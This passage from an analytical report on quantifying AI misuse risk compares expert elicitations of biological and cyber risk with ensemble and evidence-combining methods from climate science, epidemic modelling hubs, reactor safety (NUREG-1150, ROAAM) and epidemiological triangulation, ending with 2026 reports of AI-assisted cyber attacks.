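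Most of the disagreement remained even among the best predictors. The middle half of all estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range, while the middle half of the best predictors' estimates ran from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent. People can evidently agree about what novices will achieve in a laboratory and still disagree greatly about the danger, as one would expect if they hold different views about intent or the later steps of an attack.

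### What AI surveys have asked

In published surveys and elicitations about AI misuse, researchers have mostly asked experts to estimate the overall risk or the values in a model that someone else built.

| Exercise | People | What they estimated | Whose causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk survey, 2025 | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Overall risk, given various AI capabilities and safeguards | Each person's own, unstated |
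| Survey on the Active Site trial | 47 experts, 30 superforecasters | Trial results and overall risk | Each person's own, unstated |
| Review of the six-factor biological model | 6 experts, 5 superforecasters | Each factor, then the overall result | The model's author |
| Cyber attack study | 9 experts | Ten factors at five levels of AI capability | The researchers |

In the first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* was 0.3 per cent. Experts also gave *conditional* forecasts, which are estimates of the same risk if something else is true. The median rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI models had reached several capabilities, including matching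 a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Conditional forecasts show what experts think a test result would imply before anyone has the result. They are also useful for judging safeguards. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the survey, reports that respondents' estimates fell back close to the original level when they assumed measures such as mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, along with safeguards on the models. But people who agree on an estimate of 1.5 per cent may still have different routes to harm in mind, and so disagree about which safeguards to adopt.

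Respondents expected these capabilities no earlier than 2030, yet tests by the institute and SecureBio showed that models had already reached some of them. If all the conditions had been met, the experts' own answers would imply a risk closer to 1.5 than to 0.3 per cent. After those tests, the institute started its survey about the Active Site trial, and the median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different respondents and defined an outbreak slightly differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The results may still be a sign that people react less to a real test result than they predict they will.

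Parry and colleagues' survey also included conditional forecasts about a future trial. The median estimate of the risk was 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks. Estimates were much closer together in the second round, after respondents had seen the real trial results and one another's forecasts. Respondents may have learned from the evidence or moved towards the group, and telling which would require knowing whether their reasons had changed. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise asked for judgements about the overall threat in its 2026 survey of 111 people, mostly from US national security.

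### Values for someone else's model

Reviewers of Righetti's model of biological attacks estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1 per cent without advanced AI and 0.6 per cent with it. His own figures were 0.15 and 1.0 per cent. The reviewers' medians for expected deaths were 2,000 a year without advanced AI and 8,000 with it, and his were 2,000 and 14,000. He says the two sets of estimates mostly match, with the reviewers' somewhat lower.

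The difference could still matter to a company that set its threshold in dollars. Righetti values his increase of 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, which he treats as enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. At the same value per life, the gap of 6,000 deaths between the reviewers' two medians comes to about $50 billion, half his figure. The gap between medians is only a rough guide to the increase a typical reviewer expected.

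Righetti calculated the reviewers' range for the chance with AI, 0.1 to 3.3 per cent, by taking the median of their low estimates and the median of their high ones. The range therefore shows how uncertain a typical reviewer was, but not how much the reviewers disagreed. They were also assessing an existing analysis, so its figures may have influenced their estimates.

SaferAI's study of ransomware attacks used a version of the *Delphi* method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They asked each expert for 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, how confident they were that the true value lay in that range, and their reasons. Superforecasters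 ran the discussion between the two rounds.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't go above 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign they could be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. A low correlation could indicate overconfidence, but an expert with a different and well-founded theory of the attack would also have reason not to widen their range.

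One expert gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues suspect that this person ignored the baseline. Someone who thought the baseline was wrong, or that AI would get in attackers' way, could have given the same answer. The study fixed the steps of the attack and how they combined, so an expert who objected to the model could express the objection in numbers only by changing a value.

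SaferAI's five simulated experts worked within the same structure but gave much lower estimates of quantities than the human experts. They also sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI that could do a harder task, even though their instructions said it could do all the easier ones too. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they saw all the tasks together and felt they should give rising numbers.

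The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. SSHAC accepts equal weights only when a panel is an unbiased sample of informed opinion. Five characters played by one model are unlikely to be such a sample, because they share the same training and so may share the same assumptions about how an attack works.

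## Running several models side by side

Climate scientists have a similar problem with their computer models, many of which share code. They still run an *ensemble*, a set of dozens of different models, on the same question because no single model is clearly right. They have learned a good deal about how to read the results, and epidemiologists now run ensembles of disease models too.

### The climate ensemble

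Research centres around the world build their own climate models and run them on the same scenarios, such as a given path of future emissions, so the spread of results mostly reflects differences between the models. A much-studied result is *climate sensitivity*, how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) assessed climate sensitivity in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, written for the sixth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. They report that most of the spread in the models' estimates comes from clouds, especially low ones. These are too small for the models to represent directly, so each model uses simplified rules for them. The estimates have not converged after decades of work, and the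 spread in the latest generation of models, CMIP6, is wider than in the one before.

The spread of results across models depends partly on which models were built and published, so it shouldn't be read as a probability distribution. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18 per cent of CMIP6 climate models have a sensitivity above 5°C, but that doesn't mean there is an 18 per cent chance that the true figure is above 5°C. The models are not a random sample of all possible climate models. Forster and colleagues describe them as families, because modelling centres borrow code from one another and sometimes share whole components. If five models use the same rules for clouds, a mistake in those rules counts five times. Centres may also retune or drop a model that gives odd results before anyone else sees it, which could make the published spread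 too narrow.

Earlier IPCC reports mostly treated each model as an equally valid estimate, a practice called "model democracy". This worked reasonably well as long as the spread of the models roughly matched other evidence. But 27 per cent of the CMIP6 models were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. In some of them, the higher sensitivity came from efforts to make certain clouds more realistic, so improving one part of a model can make the whole model less plausible.

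### Four lines of evidence

For the sixth assessment, Forster and colleagues stopped counting the models' own sensitivities as evidence, mainly because the models already contributed to the other evidence and would have been counted twice. They used four lines of evidence instead. The first, *process understanding*, builds an estimate from separate effects, such as clouds and water vapour. The second uses thermometer records of warming, and the third uses ancient climates. The fourth, *emergent constraints*, uses the disagreement between models. For example, if models with a higher sensitivity also show more warming since the 1970s, the observed warming indicates which sensitivities are realistic.

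The thermometer record allows a short calculation. Between the late nineteenth century and 2006–2019, human and natural influences added about 2.20 watts of heating per square metre (ΔF). About 0.59 watts of this (ΔN) were still accumulating, mainly in the oceans. The planet had warmed by 1.03°C (ΔT), which was enough to send the rest back to space. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.93 watts (F₂ₓ), so

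sensitivity = F₂ₓ × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN) = 3.93 × 1.03 / (2.20 − 0.59) ≈ 2.5°C

Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 1.6 to 4.8°C. But the formula also assumes that clouds and other feedbacks will respond to future warming as they have so far. Forster and colleagues expect them to amplify it more as the geographical pattern of warming changes. One way of allowing for this raises the estimate to 3.5°C and widens the range to 1.7 to 13.8°C. Because the adjustment barely changes the lower end but nearly triples the upper end, Forster and colleagues used this line of evidence only to set a lower limit.

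| Line of evidence | Central value | At least 90 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4°C | 2.1 to 7.7°C |
| Recorded warming | 2.5 to 3.5°C | Above 1.8°C |
| Ancient climates | 3.3 to 3.4°C | Above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4 to 3.3°C | 1.5 to 5.0°C |
| All four combined | 3°C | 2.0 to 5.0°C |

The combined range is narrower than any single line of evidence could support. For instance, process understanding can't exclude a sensitivity of 7°C, but the emergent constraints make it unlikely. Forster and colleagues thought it improbable that all four lines were wrong in the same direction. The lines are not fully independent, though, because each relies partly on climate models. Forster and colleagues were also less confident in the upper limit of 5°C than in the rest of the result.

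The four lines of climate evidence can correct one another because they all estimate the same quantity. AI misuse assessors also have several kinds of evidence, such as trials, benchmarks and historical cases. But a laboratory trial and a history of weapons programmes mostly cover different steps of the pathway, so they are less able to correct each other.

Matching the past is a weaker test of a model than it seems. Forster and colleagues found that climate models with very high or very low sensitivity could reproduce the warming since the nineteenth century. A model that is too sensitive can still get the right temperature if it also overstates the cooling from air pollution. Warming since the 1970s distinguishes the models better because that cooling changed less over that period.

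Carbon Brief warns that a plain average of the CMIP6 climate models now overstates future warming. In the IPCC's projections, the planet warms 15 to 29 per cent less from 2015–2020 to 2100 than in that average, depending on the scenario. Carbon Brief suggests leaving out the hottest and coldest models when studying likely outcomes, but keeping the hot ones when studying unlikely, severe outcomes.

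It also suggests asking what happens at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, separately from when the world might reach that level. Even a hot model can help with the first question, since it mainly reaches 2°C too soon. For AI, Parry and colleagues' conditional forecasts similarly separated the danger that a trial result would imply from the chance of getting that result.

### Epidemic modelling hubs

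In an epidemic modelling hub, a coordinating group writes the scenarios and separate teams run their own models on them. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes a hub that began work in December 2020 and released 14 rounds of projections over the next two years. Between four and nine teams took part in each round. They usually modelled four scenarios, which combined two settings for each of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less infectious variant of the virus.

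This set-up separates two kinds of uncertainty. The scenarios cover uncertainty about outside conditions, such as how many people will accept a vaccine. Comparing the teams' models within one scenario then shows the uncertainty that remains about how the disease spreads under those conditions.

The hub then combined the teams' results, mostly with a version of the *linear opinion pool*, which averages the probabilities that the models give to each outcome:

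P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x)

Here *P*₁(*x*) is the probability that the first model gives to outcome *x*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The main alternative, the *Vincent average*, averages the models' medians, their upper limits, and so on. Suppose one model predicts 90 to 110 deaths and another predicts 900 to 1,100 (invented figures). With equal weights, the pool gives an even chance of about 100 deaths or about 1,000. The Vincent average gives 495 to 605, which is outside both models' ranges.

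Howerton and colleagues explain that the pool treats models as different hypotheses about the world, while the Vincent average treats them as imperfect estimates of the same thing. The pool therefore better suits experts who describe different routes to harm. From the fourth round, however, the hub left out the highest and lowest values before pooling. This version performed best in the evaluation, but in a dispute about mechanisms, such trimming could remove a theory that only one team held.

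The evaluation compared the combined projections with what happened:

| Test | Combined projection | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent range contained the number of cases | 79% | 40% for a typical single model |
| 95 per cent range contained the number of hospital admissions | 80% | 42% for a typical single model |
| 95 per cent range contained the number of deaths | 78% | 42% for a typical single model |
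| Correctly predicted a rise, a fall or no change | 43% | 33% for random guesses |

Single models were badly overconfident, and combining them fixed much but not all of this. The combined projection scored best on 19 of 42 combinations of round and outcome, more often than any single model, and was among the top three on 39. It also did much better than assuming the current level would continue. It did worse than another hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, but those could usually draw on newer data.

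The combined projection was worst at predicting increases, which hospitals most need to know about. Howerton and colleagues found that when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, it had predicted a rise 24 per cent of the time and a fall 23 per cent.

All these figures come from the scenarios and weeks that turned out closest to reality, which were 31 per cent of the total. Unexpected variants overturned the assumptions of seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Running many models gives little protection against a mistake in the scenario, because every team has to use the same scenario.

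The models could also make the same error even when the scenario was about right. Before the Delta wave of 2021, the scenarios included a realistic figure for how infectious the variant was, but the combined projections missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low. The projections still gave useful warning that cases would probably rise again.

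*Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that has since made hubs easier to set up. It cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would be useful in their next public health emergency.

### Disagreements about the question

In one of the hub's later rounds, the models disagreed widely, partly because the scenario did not fully specify how immunity would fade. It gave the average duration and the minimum level of protection, but some models were very sensitive to how protection declined to that minimum. Teams can appear to disagree about the disease when they have instead made different assumptions about what the scenario left out.

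In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two. In mid-2020 they asked 16 groups, with 17 models, about a typical US county of 100,000 people where COVID-19 had closed non-essential workplaces. The groups projected what would happen over six months if workplaces stayed closed, reopened at once, or reopened at either of two points in between. The groups then saw one another's anonymized results, discussed them with an independent facilitator, and ran their models again.

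In the first round, the groups disagreed widely about how many days workplaces would be closed if they never reopened, which should have been a simple question. Some groups counted from the start of the projection and others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency. One also adjusted for essential businesses and for people who ignored the rules. In the second round, every group answered 184 days. The discussion also showed that one option, reopening when cases fell to 1 per cent of their peak, never happened in several models, so Shea and colleagues changed the figure to 5 per cent.

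Shea and colleagues did not ask the groups to agree, and encouraged them to express their remaining uncertainty more fully. The second-round projections still differed greatly in size. Some of the variation came from real scientific disagreement about which processes to include. Other causes were chance, different ways of fitting the models to data, leftover misunderstandings and assumptions that groups later wished they had changed. Every group had filled in a detailed checklist about its model, but Shea and colleagues found no feature that obviously explained the differences.

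Despite this, the models mostly agreed about which options were better. In the combined results, the median number of infections was 48,100 if workplaces reopened at once and 8,527 if they stayed closed. If they stayed closed, the combined median for deaths was 73, with the middle half of the distribution between 12 and 228. In 84 similar counties that kept restrictions in place, the actual median was 48, with the middle half between 27 and 71.

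A decision-maker can get a clear answer from models that disagree about the numbers if the models rank the options in the same order. Shea and colleagues looked for an assumption that would reverse the ranking and found none. They say such an assumption would have been a top priority for research. In AI misuse, the disputed assumptions about tacit knowledge may reverse the ranking, because they affect how much it helps to stop a model from giving instructions.

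### One average or separate answers

Shea and colleagues gave every group equal weight. *Bayesian model averaging* uses data to set the weights. If *y* is the quantity of interest, *D* the data and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on the models, then

P(y | D) = Σₖ P(y | Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ | D)

where the weight of each model is

P(Mₖ | D) = P(D | Mₖ) P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ)

Each model starts with a weight, *P*(*M*ₖ), that reflects how plausible it seemed before the data were observed. It gains weight if it assigned the observed data a higher probability than the other models did. The final estimate is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

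The main weakness is that the weights always add up to 1, so the method assumes that one of the listed models is true. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Under model A, hands-on skill is essential and 1 per cent of novices will succeed in a trial. Under model B, instructions are enough and 20 per cent will succeed. Both models start with a weight of 0.5, and in a trial of 50 novices, five succeed.

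That result is about 220 times as likely under model B as under model A, so B's weight rises to more than 0.99. The average then predicts that 19.9 per cent of the next group will succeed, although only 10 per cent of the first group did. Perhaps instructions are enough for some of the work and not for the rest, but none of the listed models includes that possibility, so the method can't give it any weight. More data will make the problem worse if later trials also have a success rate of 10 per cent, because B's weight will move even closer to 1. The assessor could still notice the problem by comparing the result with B's prediction of ten successes.

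When there is hardly any data, as with attackers' intentions, the weights stay close to their starting values, so the result depends on judgement, as it does in a logic tree. Starting all the models with equal weight also favours a theory that has several versions among them. If three of four models are versions of one theory, that theory starts with three-quarters of the weight.

Analysts can instead keep the rival results separate. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5. The table applies them to the laboratory step of the earlier invented logic tree, where experts disagreed about whether written instructions are enough.

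| Level | Treatment | What the assessor would report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identify the hazard | Some attackers might succeed |
| 1 | Worst case | Every attacker succeeds |
| 2 | Plausible upper bound | 10 per cent succeed |
| 3 | Best estimate | 0.1 per cent succeed, on the theory with more weight |
| 4 | A single risk curve | About 3 per cent succeed on average |
| 5 | Several risk curves | 10 per cent if instructions are enough (weight 0.3), 0.1 per cent if they are not (weight 0.7) |

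(The last two levels use curves like Kaplan and Garrick's, which single numbers replace here to keep the example short.)

Levels 3 and 4 give answers that differ thirtyfold, even though both come from the same beliefs. Only level 5 shows that there are two theories. But an analyst can also produce several curves from one theory by varying the numbers inside a single model, roughly as in Righetti's ranges for the yearly chance of an epidemic.

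Separate answers leave more work to the reader, who still has to make one decision. Without weights, they can also make a far-fetched theory look as credible as a well-supported one. Level 5 avoids this by reporting the weights next to the results, so anyone who needs an average can calculate it. The IPCC's sea level projections also show the most disputed ice-sheet processes separately. If every theory leads to the same decision, though, the extra detail may not be worth the effort.

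### Nine scenarios are not nine models of one scenario

None of the main quantitative assessments of AI misuse, by Righetti, SaferAI and Google DeepMind, runs models with different causal structures on the same question. Less prominent work may have done so.

Each of SaferAI's nine cyber models covers a different scenario, such as phishing by amateurs or espionage by the most capable states, so they are not an ensemble. All nine use the same four-factor formula.

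Damage estimates for different scenarios can be added together, because phishing and espionage can both happen in the same year. If three scenarios cause $1 million, $2 million and $3 million of damage (invented figures), the total is $6 million. If those figures come from three models of one scenario, they are alternative estimates of the same damage, so adding them would make no sense.

Some of SaferAI's scenarios come in pairs, such as ransomware attacks on small and on large companies. Murray and colleagues designed these pairs to explore whether AI lets attackers target larger and better-defended organizations. The difference between the two results therefore reflects the change of target, and doesn't show how much either estimate depends on the model's structure.

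For SaferAI's models, Murray and colleagues also considered attack trees, which map the possible routes through a specific network, but thought these would need too much data and too many expert estimates. They also mention the Cyber Kill Chain, another standard way of dividing an attack into steps. The models they built on the MITRE catalogue are simplified, since real attackers may use a tactic several times, partly succeed with one, or use one that helps but isn't essential.

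Murray and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and give sensible reasons for them. But all nine models share them, much as related climate models share code. If the simplifications make attacks look too hard, they may do so in every scenario, and comparing the nine results would not reveal the error. A second team could show how much the simplifications matter by modelling the same ransomware attack in another way.

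Surveys that ask experts for the overall risk come closer to an ensemble, but they don't record the experts' own theories. Shea and colleagues see an advantage here for models over individual experts, since a modelling team can document its assumptions and others can look for the ones that matter.

There are also few complete models to compare. Touzet and colleagues find that most published work on AI risk either builds scenarios or estimates risks, without joining the two. Even with more models, assessors of biological misuse would lack the weekly case counts that the COVID-19 hub used to score its models. Ransomware would be easier to start with, because there are enough past attacks to test at least the baseline.

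## Evidence that can decide between mechanisms

Comparing models can show that a dispute matters, but to find out who is right, assessors need evidence that the rival theories predict differently. For ransomware and epidemics, some of that evidence comes from past cases. Reactor engineers had no past cases in the late 1980s, when they argued over whether molten fuel could breach the steel wall of a common type of reactor containment. They made progress by changing the question they asked the experts.

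### Six experts and a steel wall

The Mark I containment surrounds many older boiling water reactors, including those at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Its main chamber, the drywell, has a steel shell. If the core melted through the bottom of the reactor vessel, the debris would land on a concrete floor. It could then flow out through a doorway and across the drywell floor until it touched the steel. The NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to the NUREG-1150 study, describes how the debris could then melt through the shell or heat it until the pressure inside tore it open. Either would probably happen within an hour of the debris leaving the vessel.

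NUREG-1150 put the question to six experienced accident analysts from universities, national laboratories and industry. The study defined 48 cases so that the analysts would not disagree merely because they imagined different accidents. The cases combined three rates of flow from the vessel with two settings each for the vessel's pressure, the amount of unoxidized metal in the debris, how far the debris was above its melting point, and whether water covered the floor.

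The experts agreed that the shell would fail somewhere between 1,100 and 1,300 kelvin (about 830 to 1,030°C). But when they judged the same accident, most put the probability of failure very close to 0 or 1. For many of the accidents, about half were almost certain the shell would fail, and the others were just as certain it would hold.

In one case with a slow flow and a dry floor, three experts answered 1 and three answered 0, so the average was 0.5. Adding water to the floor changed one expert's answer from 1 to 0, which lowered the average to 0.33. Across all 48 cases, the averages ran from 0.33 to 0.87. The NRC warns that these averages can mislead, because a reader who saw only them would think the experts were unsure, when most were confident and contradicted one another.

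The experts seemed to agree that the biggest uncertainty was the state of the debris and the floor at the start. Yet they still disagreed when the study fixed those conditions, so more data on them would not have settled the matter. One important disagreement was about what limits the debris's spread. Some thought it was how easily the mixture of debris and concrete flows, and others thought it was how fast the mixture loses heat. Kazimi, one of the six panellists, calculated in *On the Liner Failure Potential in MARK-1 Boiling Water Reactors* (1989) that the melt might cool to its freezing point before it reached the shell, particularly if it was mostly oxides.

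The study gave each expert equal weight. Its analysts reasoned that under given conditions the shell either fails or doesn't, so they turned a probability of 0.3 into certain failure in 30 per cent of simulation runs and no failure in the other 70 per cent. Each run therefore assumed one answer or the other, but the averages in the results combined them. Given core damage, the mean probability that the containment would fail early was 0.56. With melt-through assumed impossible, it was 0.20. Someone who was sure that the shell would hold should therefore have put the probability of early failure at about 0.20, and someone who was sure that it would fail should have put it well above 0.56.

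Accidents with melt-through made up about 70 per cent of the plant's estimated risk of later cancer deaths and 60 per cent of its estimated risk of early deaths. More than half of the estimated risk therefore depended on a question that had split the panel.

### Theofanous's method

Theo Theofanous, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, approached the dispute with what he called the risk-oriented accident analysis methodology, or ROAAM. *The probability of Mark-1 liner failure*, a 1991 summary, explains that the framework was designed to let different groups quantify different parts of the problem. The study collected the earlier research, and most of the people whose work it used were asked to comment. Their comments were published with the replies. The hope was that other groups would later supply their own figures for separate parts, so that the field could aim for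 "convergence and closure".

Theofanous, Yan and Eltawila (1993), in *The Probability of Liner Failure in a Mark-I Containment, Part I*, traced the physical events that would bring debris into contact with the liner and linked them in a probabilistic framework. Where uncertainty about the models allowed very different kinds of behaviour, they could treat each as a separate scenario. One companion paper covered how the melt leaves the vessel and spreads. Another, *Part III* by Amarasooriya, Yan and colleagues (1993), covered how the melt reacts with concrete and attacks the steel. For the reaction with concrete, the main quantity was how far the melt would be above its melting point over time.

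Twenty years later, a group that wanted to use ROAAM for Nordic reactors set out its logic. Kudinov, Galushin and colleagues (2014), in *A Framework for Assessment of Severe Accident Management Effectiveness*, start from the idea that a structure fails when the load on it, *L*, is at least as great as its capacity, *C*:

P(failure) = P(L ≥ C)

For the liner, we can think of the load as the temperature the steel reaches and the capacity as the temperature at which it fails. The panel already roughly agreed on the capacity, so its members mainly disagreed about the load.

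ROAAM then separates *causal relations*, the parts of the problem that physics can determine, from *intangibles*, which vary too much to calculate. Research can reduce uncertainty about causal relations. Analysts can only put limits on the intangibles, and they do so with a rough scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | Fits known trends, but only at the edge of the plausible range |
| 1/100 | Outside the reasonable range, but nobody can rule it out |
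| 1/1000 | Physically unreasonable, and people can argue positively against it |

If failure requires one event from the top row and an independent one from the middle row, the score is 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1000, which counts as physically unreasonable. The scale is arbitrary, so analysts translate the final score back into words. They want to show that failure is unreasonable, or find out what changes to the plant would make it so, rather than estimate its probability.

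The method also has experts review the numbers instead of supplying them. A reviewer who thinks a documented calculation is wrong has to say where the error is, whereas a member of the NUREG-1150 panel could answer 0 and leave the analysts to average it with someone else's 1.

In 1993 a follow-up, *The probability of Mark-I containment failure by melt-attack of the liner*, added independent evaluations of parts of the problem by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Argonne and Sandia national laboratories, and the engineering company ANATECH. It concluded that the results had converged enough "to recognize that the issue has been resolved". This conclusion would be more convincing coming from the method's critics, because the follow-up was itself part of carrying out ROAAM. Still, four outside groups had done their own analyses, which is better evidence than a vote.

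Reactor analysts now generally treat melt-through as unlikely if water covers the drywell floor and as close to certain if the floor is dry. The panel's averages barely reflected this difference. In the slow-flow case, water appeared to reduce the chance of failure by only a third, because two of the three experts who expected failure thought water would make little difference. Anyone who used those averages to decide whether a plant needed another way to get water onto the floor would have badly underestimated the benefit of adding one.

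NRC staff had recommended an alternative water supply for Mark I reactors and their drywell sprays in January 1989, before the new method produced its results. According to a later NRC history, they did not recommend curbs to hold back the debris. The commissioners left most of the staff's proposals, including the water supply, to reviews of individual plants.

### Where the method would struggle with misuse

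Kudinov and colleagues found ROAAM harder to apply to Nordic reactors, where the melt would fall into a deep pool of water. Without the pool, the debris would quickly destroy seals in the containment floor, but the pool makes a steam explosion possible. Debris that leaves the vessel later produces less heat from radioactive decay but may be hotter when it comes out. When the steps affect one another this much, separate groups can't easily analyze one step each. Pessimistic assumptions don't help much either if only a particular course of events leads to failure, because nobody knows in advance which assumptions are pessimistic.

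No published assessment of AI misuse seems to have used ROAAM, but it would suit parts of the biological dispute. Experiments can determine separately whether novices choose the right pieces of DNA and whether they can join them. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar when they used laboratory notebooks to distinguish bad plans from poor bench work. An attacker's intentions are more like an intangible, but they are harder to put limits on than the intangibles in a reactor, because attackers can respond to the defender's actions.

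ROAAM was also applied to a dispute in which both sides accepted the same physics and could recognise a good calculation. Historians of weapons programmes and people who test AI models don't share such a standard. They might split the question into parts and then disagree about what counts as an answer to each.

### Studies with different flaws

Epidemiologists often can't break a disease into steps and calculate each one, so they compare several kinds of study of the same question, each likely to be wrong for a different reason. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, call this *triangulation*. The studies' main biases must be unrelated, and the method is most convincing when those biases would push the results in opposite directions, because bias is then a poor explanation for any agreement between the studies.

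The link between smoking and lung cancer is the classic case. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that, among patients interviewed in London hospitals, 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. The link might have looked too strong if the cancer patients exaggerated their past smoking, or too weak because smoking also causes some of the other men's illnesses. From 1951 Doll and Hill followed about 40,000 British doctors, asking about their smoking first and then recording who died. Illness could not distort those answers in the same way, and the link was still there.

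Neither kind of study could rule out a hidden cause. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Following more doctors would not have ruled this out.

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, in which they worked out how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some hidden trait multiplies the risk of cancer by *R*. A share *p*₁ of smokers have the trait, and a share *p*₀ of non-smokers. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then

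r = [1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

If the trait is more common in smokers, *r* can't be greater than *p*₁/*p*₀, however dangerous the trait is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain that difference the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. A trait that 90 per cent of smokers and 30 per cent of non-smokers had could explain at most a threefold difference. *r* also can't be greater than *R*, so the trait would have to multiply the risk at least ninefold by itself.

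Nobody had found such a trait. Cornfield's argument doesn't prove that none exists, but anyone who proposes one now has to show that it meets a numerical test. Later evidence showed that people who gave up smoking had a lower risk than those who continued. Quitting doesn't change anyone's genes, although a critic could reply that people who manage to quit had different genes from the start.

Cornfield's argument is much weaker for small effects. If attackers who choose to use AI succeed 1.4 times as often as others, a modest difference in skill between the two groups could explain the gap. Trials avoid most of this problem by assigning people to groups at random, but it remains in records of real attacks.

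Trials have other biases, some of which run in opposite directions. The computer-based biology trial by Zhang and colleagues included no laboratory work, so it probably overstates how much AI would help someone complete a real project. The Active Site trial included laboratory work but tested older models, so it may understate what AI could do now. The trials used different tasks, and each also has biases in the other direction, such as Active Site's well-stocked laboratory, so their results shouldn't be treated as upper and lower limits. No published assessment of AI misuse seems to have deliberately planned a set of studies with opposing biases.

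### Predictions made in advance

People can usually explain a result after they have seen it, as both sides in the dispute about hands-on skill did after the Active Site trial. A result is harder to explain away if it contradicts a prediction they made beforehand.

Murray and colleagues propose using SaferAI's risk models to predict the size of the effect in cyber uplift studies, registering the predictions before the studies begin, and then comparing them with the results. They expect this to be the least noisy test available, though they admit that it isn't always obvious how to turn a risk model's output into something an uplift study can measure. They also compare independent methods, but recognise that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

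They also propose checking the models against records of real attacks. Security firms, and large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, see enough attacks that they might notice a change in how often attackers attempt a particular step or succeed at it. For example, one of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve nearly all of the BountyBench tasks, each criminal group will carry out many more "double extortion" attacks, in which the attackers lock a victim's data and also threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security firms to see. If a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage but losses stayed flat from year to year, they would count that as significant evidence against the model.

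Predicting how many attacks each group makes is more useful for deciding between mechanisms than predicting the total. The total would double if there were twice as many groups or if each group made twice as many attacks, so a model could predict it correctly while assuming the wrong mechanism. Testing a prediction about each group requires working out which attacks came from the same group, which criminals try to make difficult.

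### Cyber attacks in the autumn of 2026

The records from autumn 2026 are the best chance so far to compare theories of AI misuse with events. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

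This fits the theory that AI mainly increases the volume of attacks, and counts against the idea that AI is already giving attackers new methods. It is weaker evidence on whether AI helps novices, because an attacker can use a method the security centre already knows but that he or she could not have managed a year earlier. The reported rise also doesn't show whether attackers have moved on to smaller organisations and more obscure software, as Carlini and colleagues expected.

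Japan has more precise figures for the increase but less precise information about its cause. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest.

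Reasoning like Cornfield's helps a little with the Japanese figures. Any rival explanation has to be big enough to produce an eightfold rise, which rules out a slight improvement in how carefully companies report breaches. A newly discovered flaw in a widely used product could still explain the rise, as could a break-in at one supplier with hundreds of customers who each have to file a report. In those cases many of the 830 reports would describe one event.

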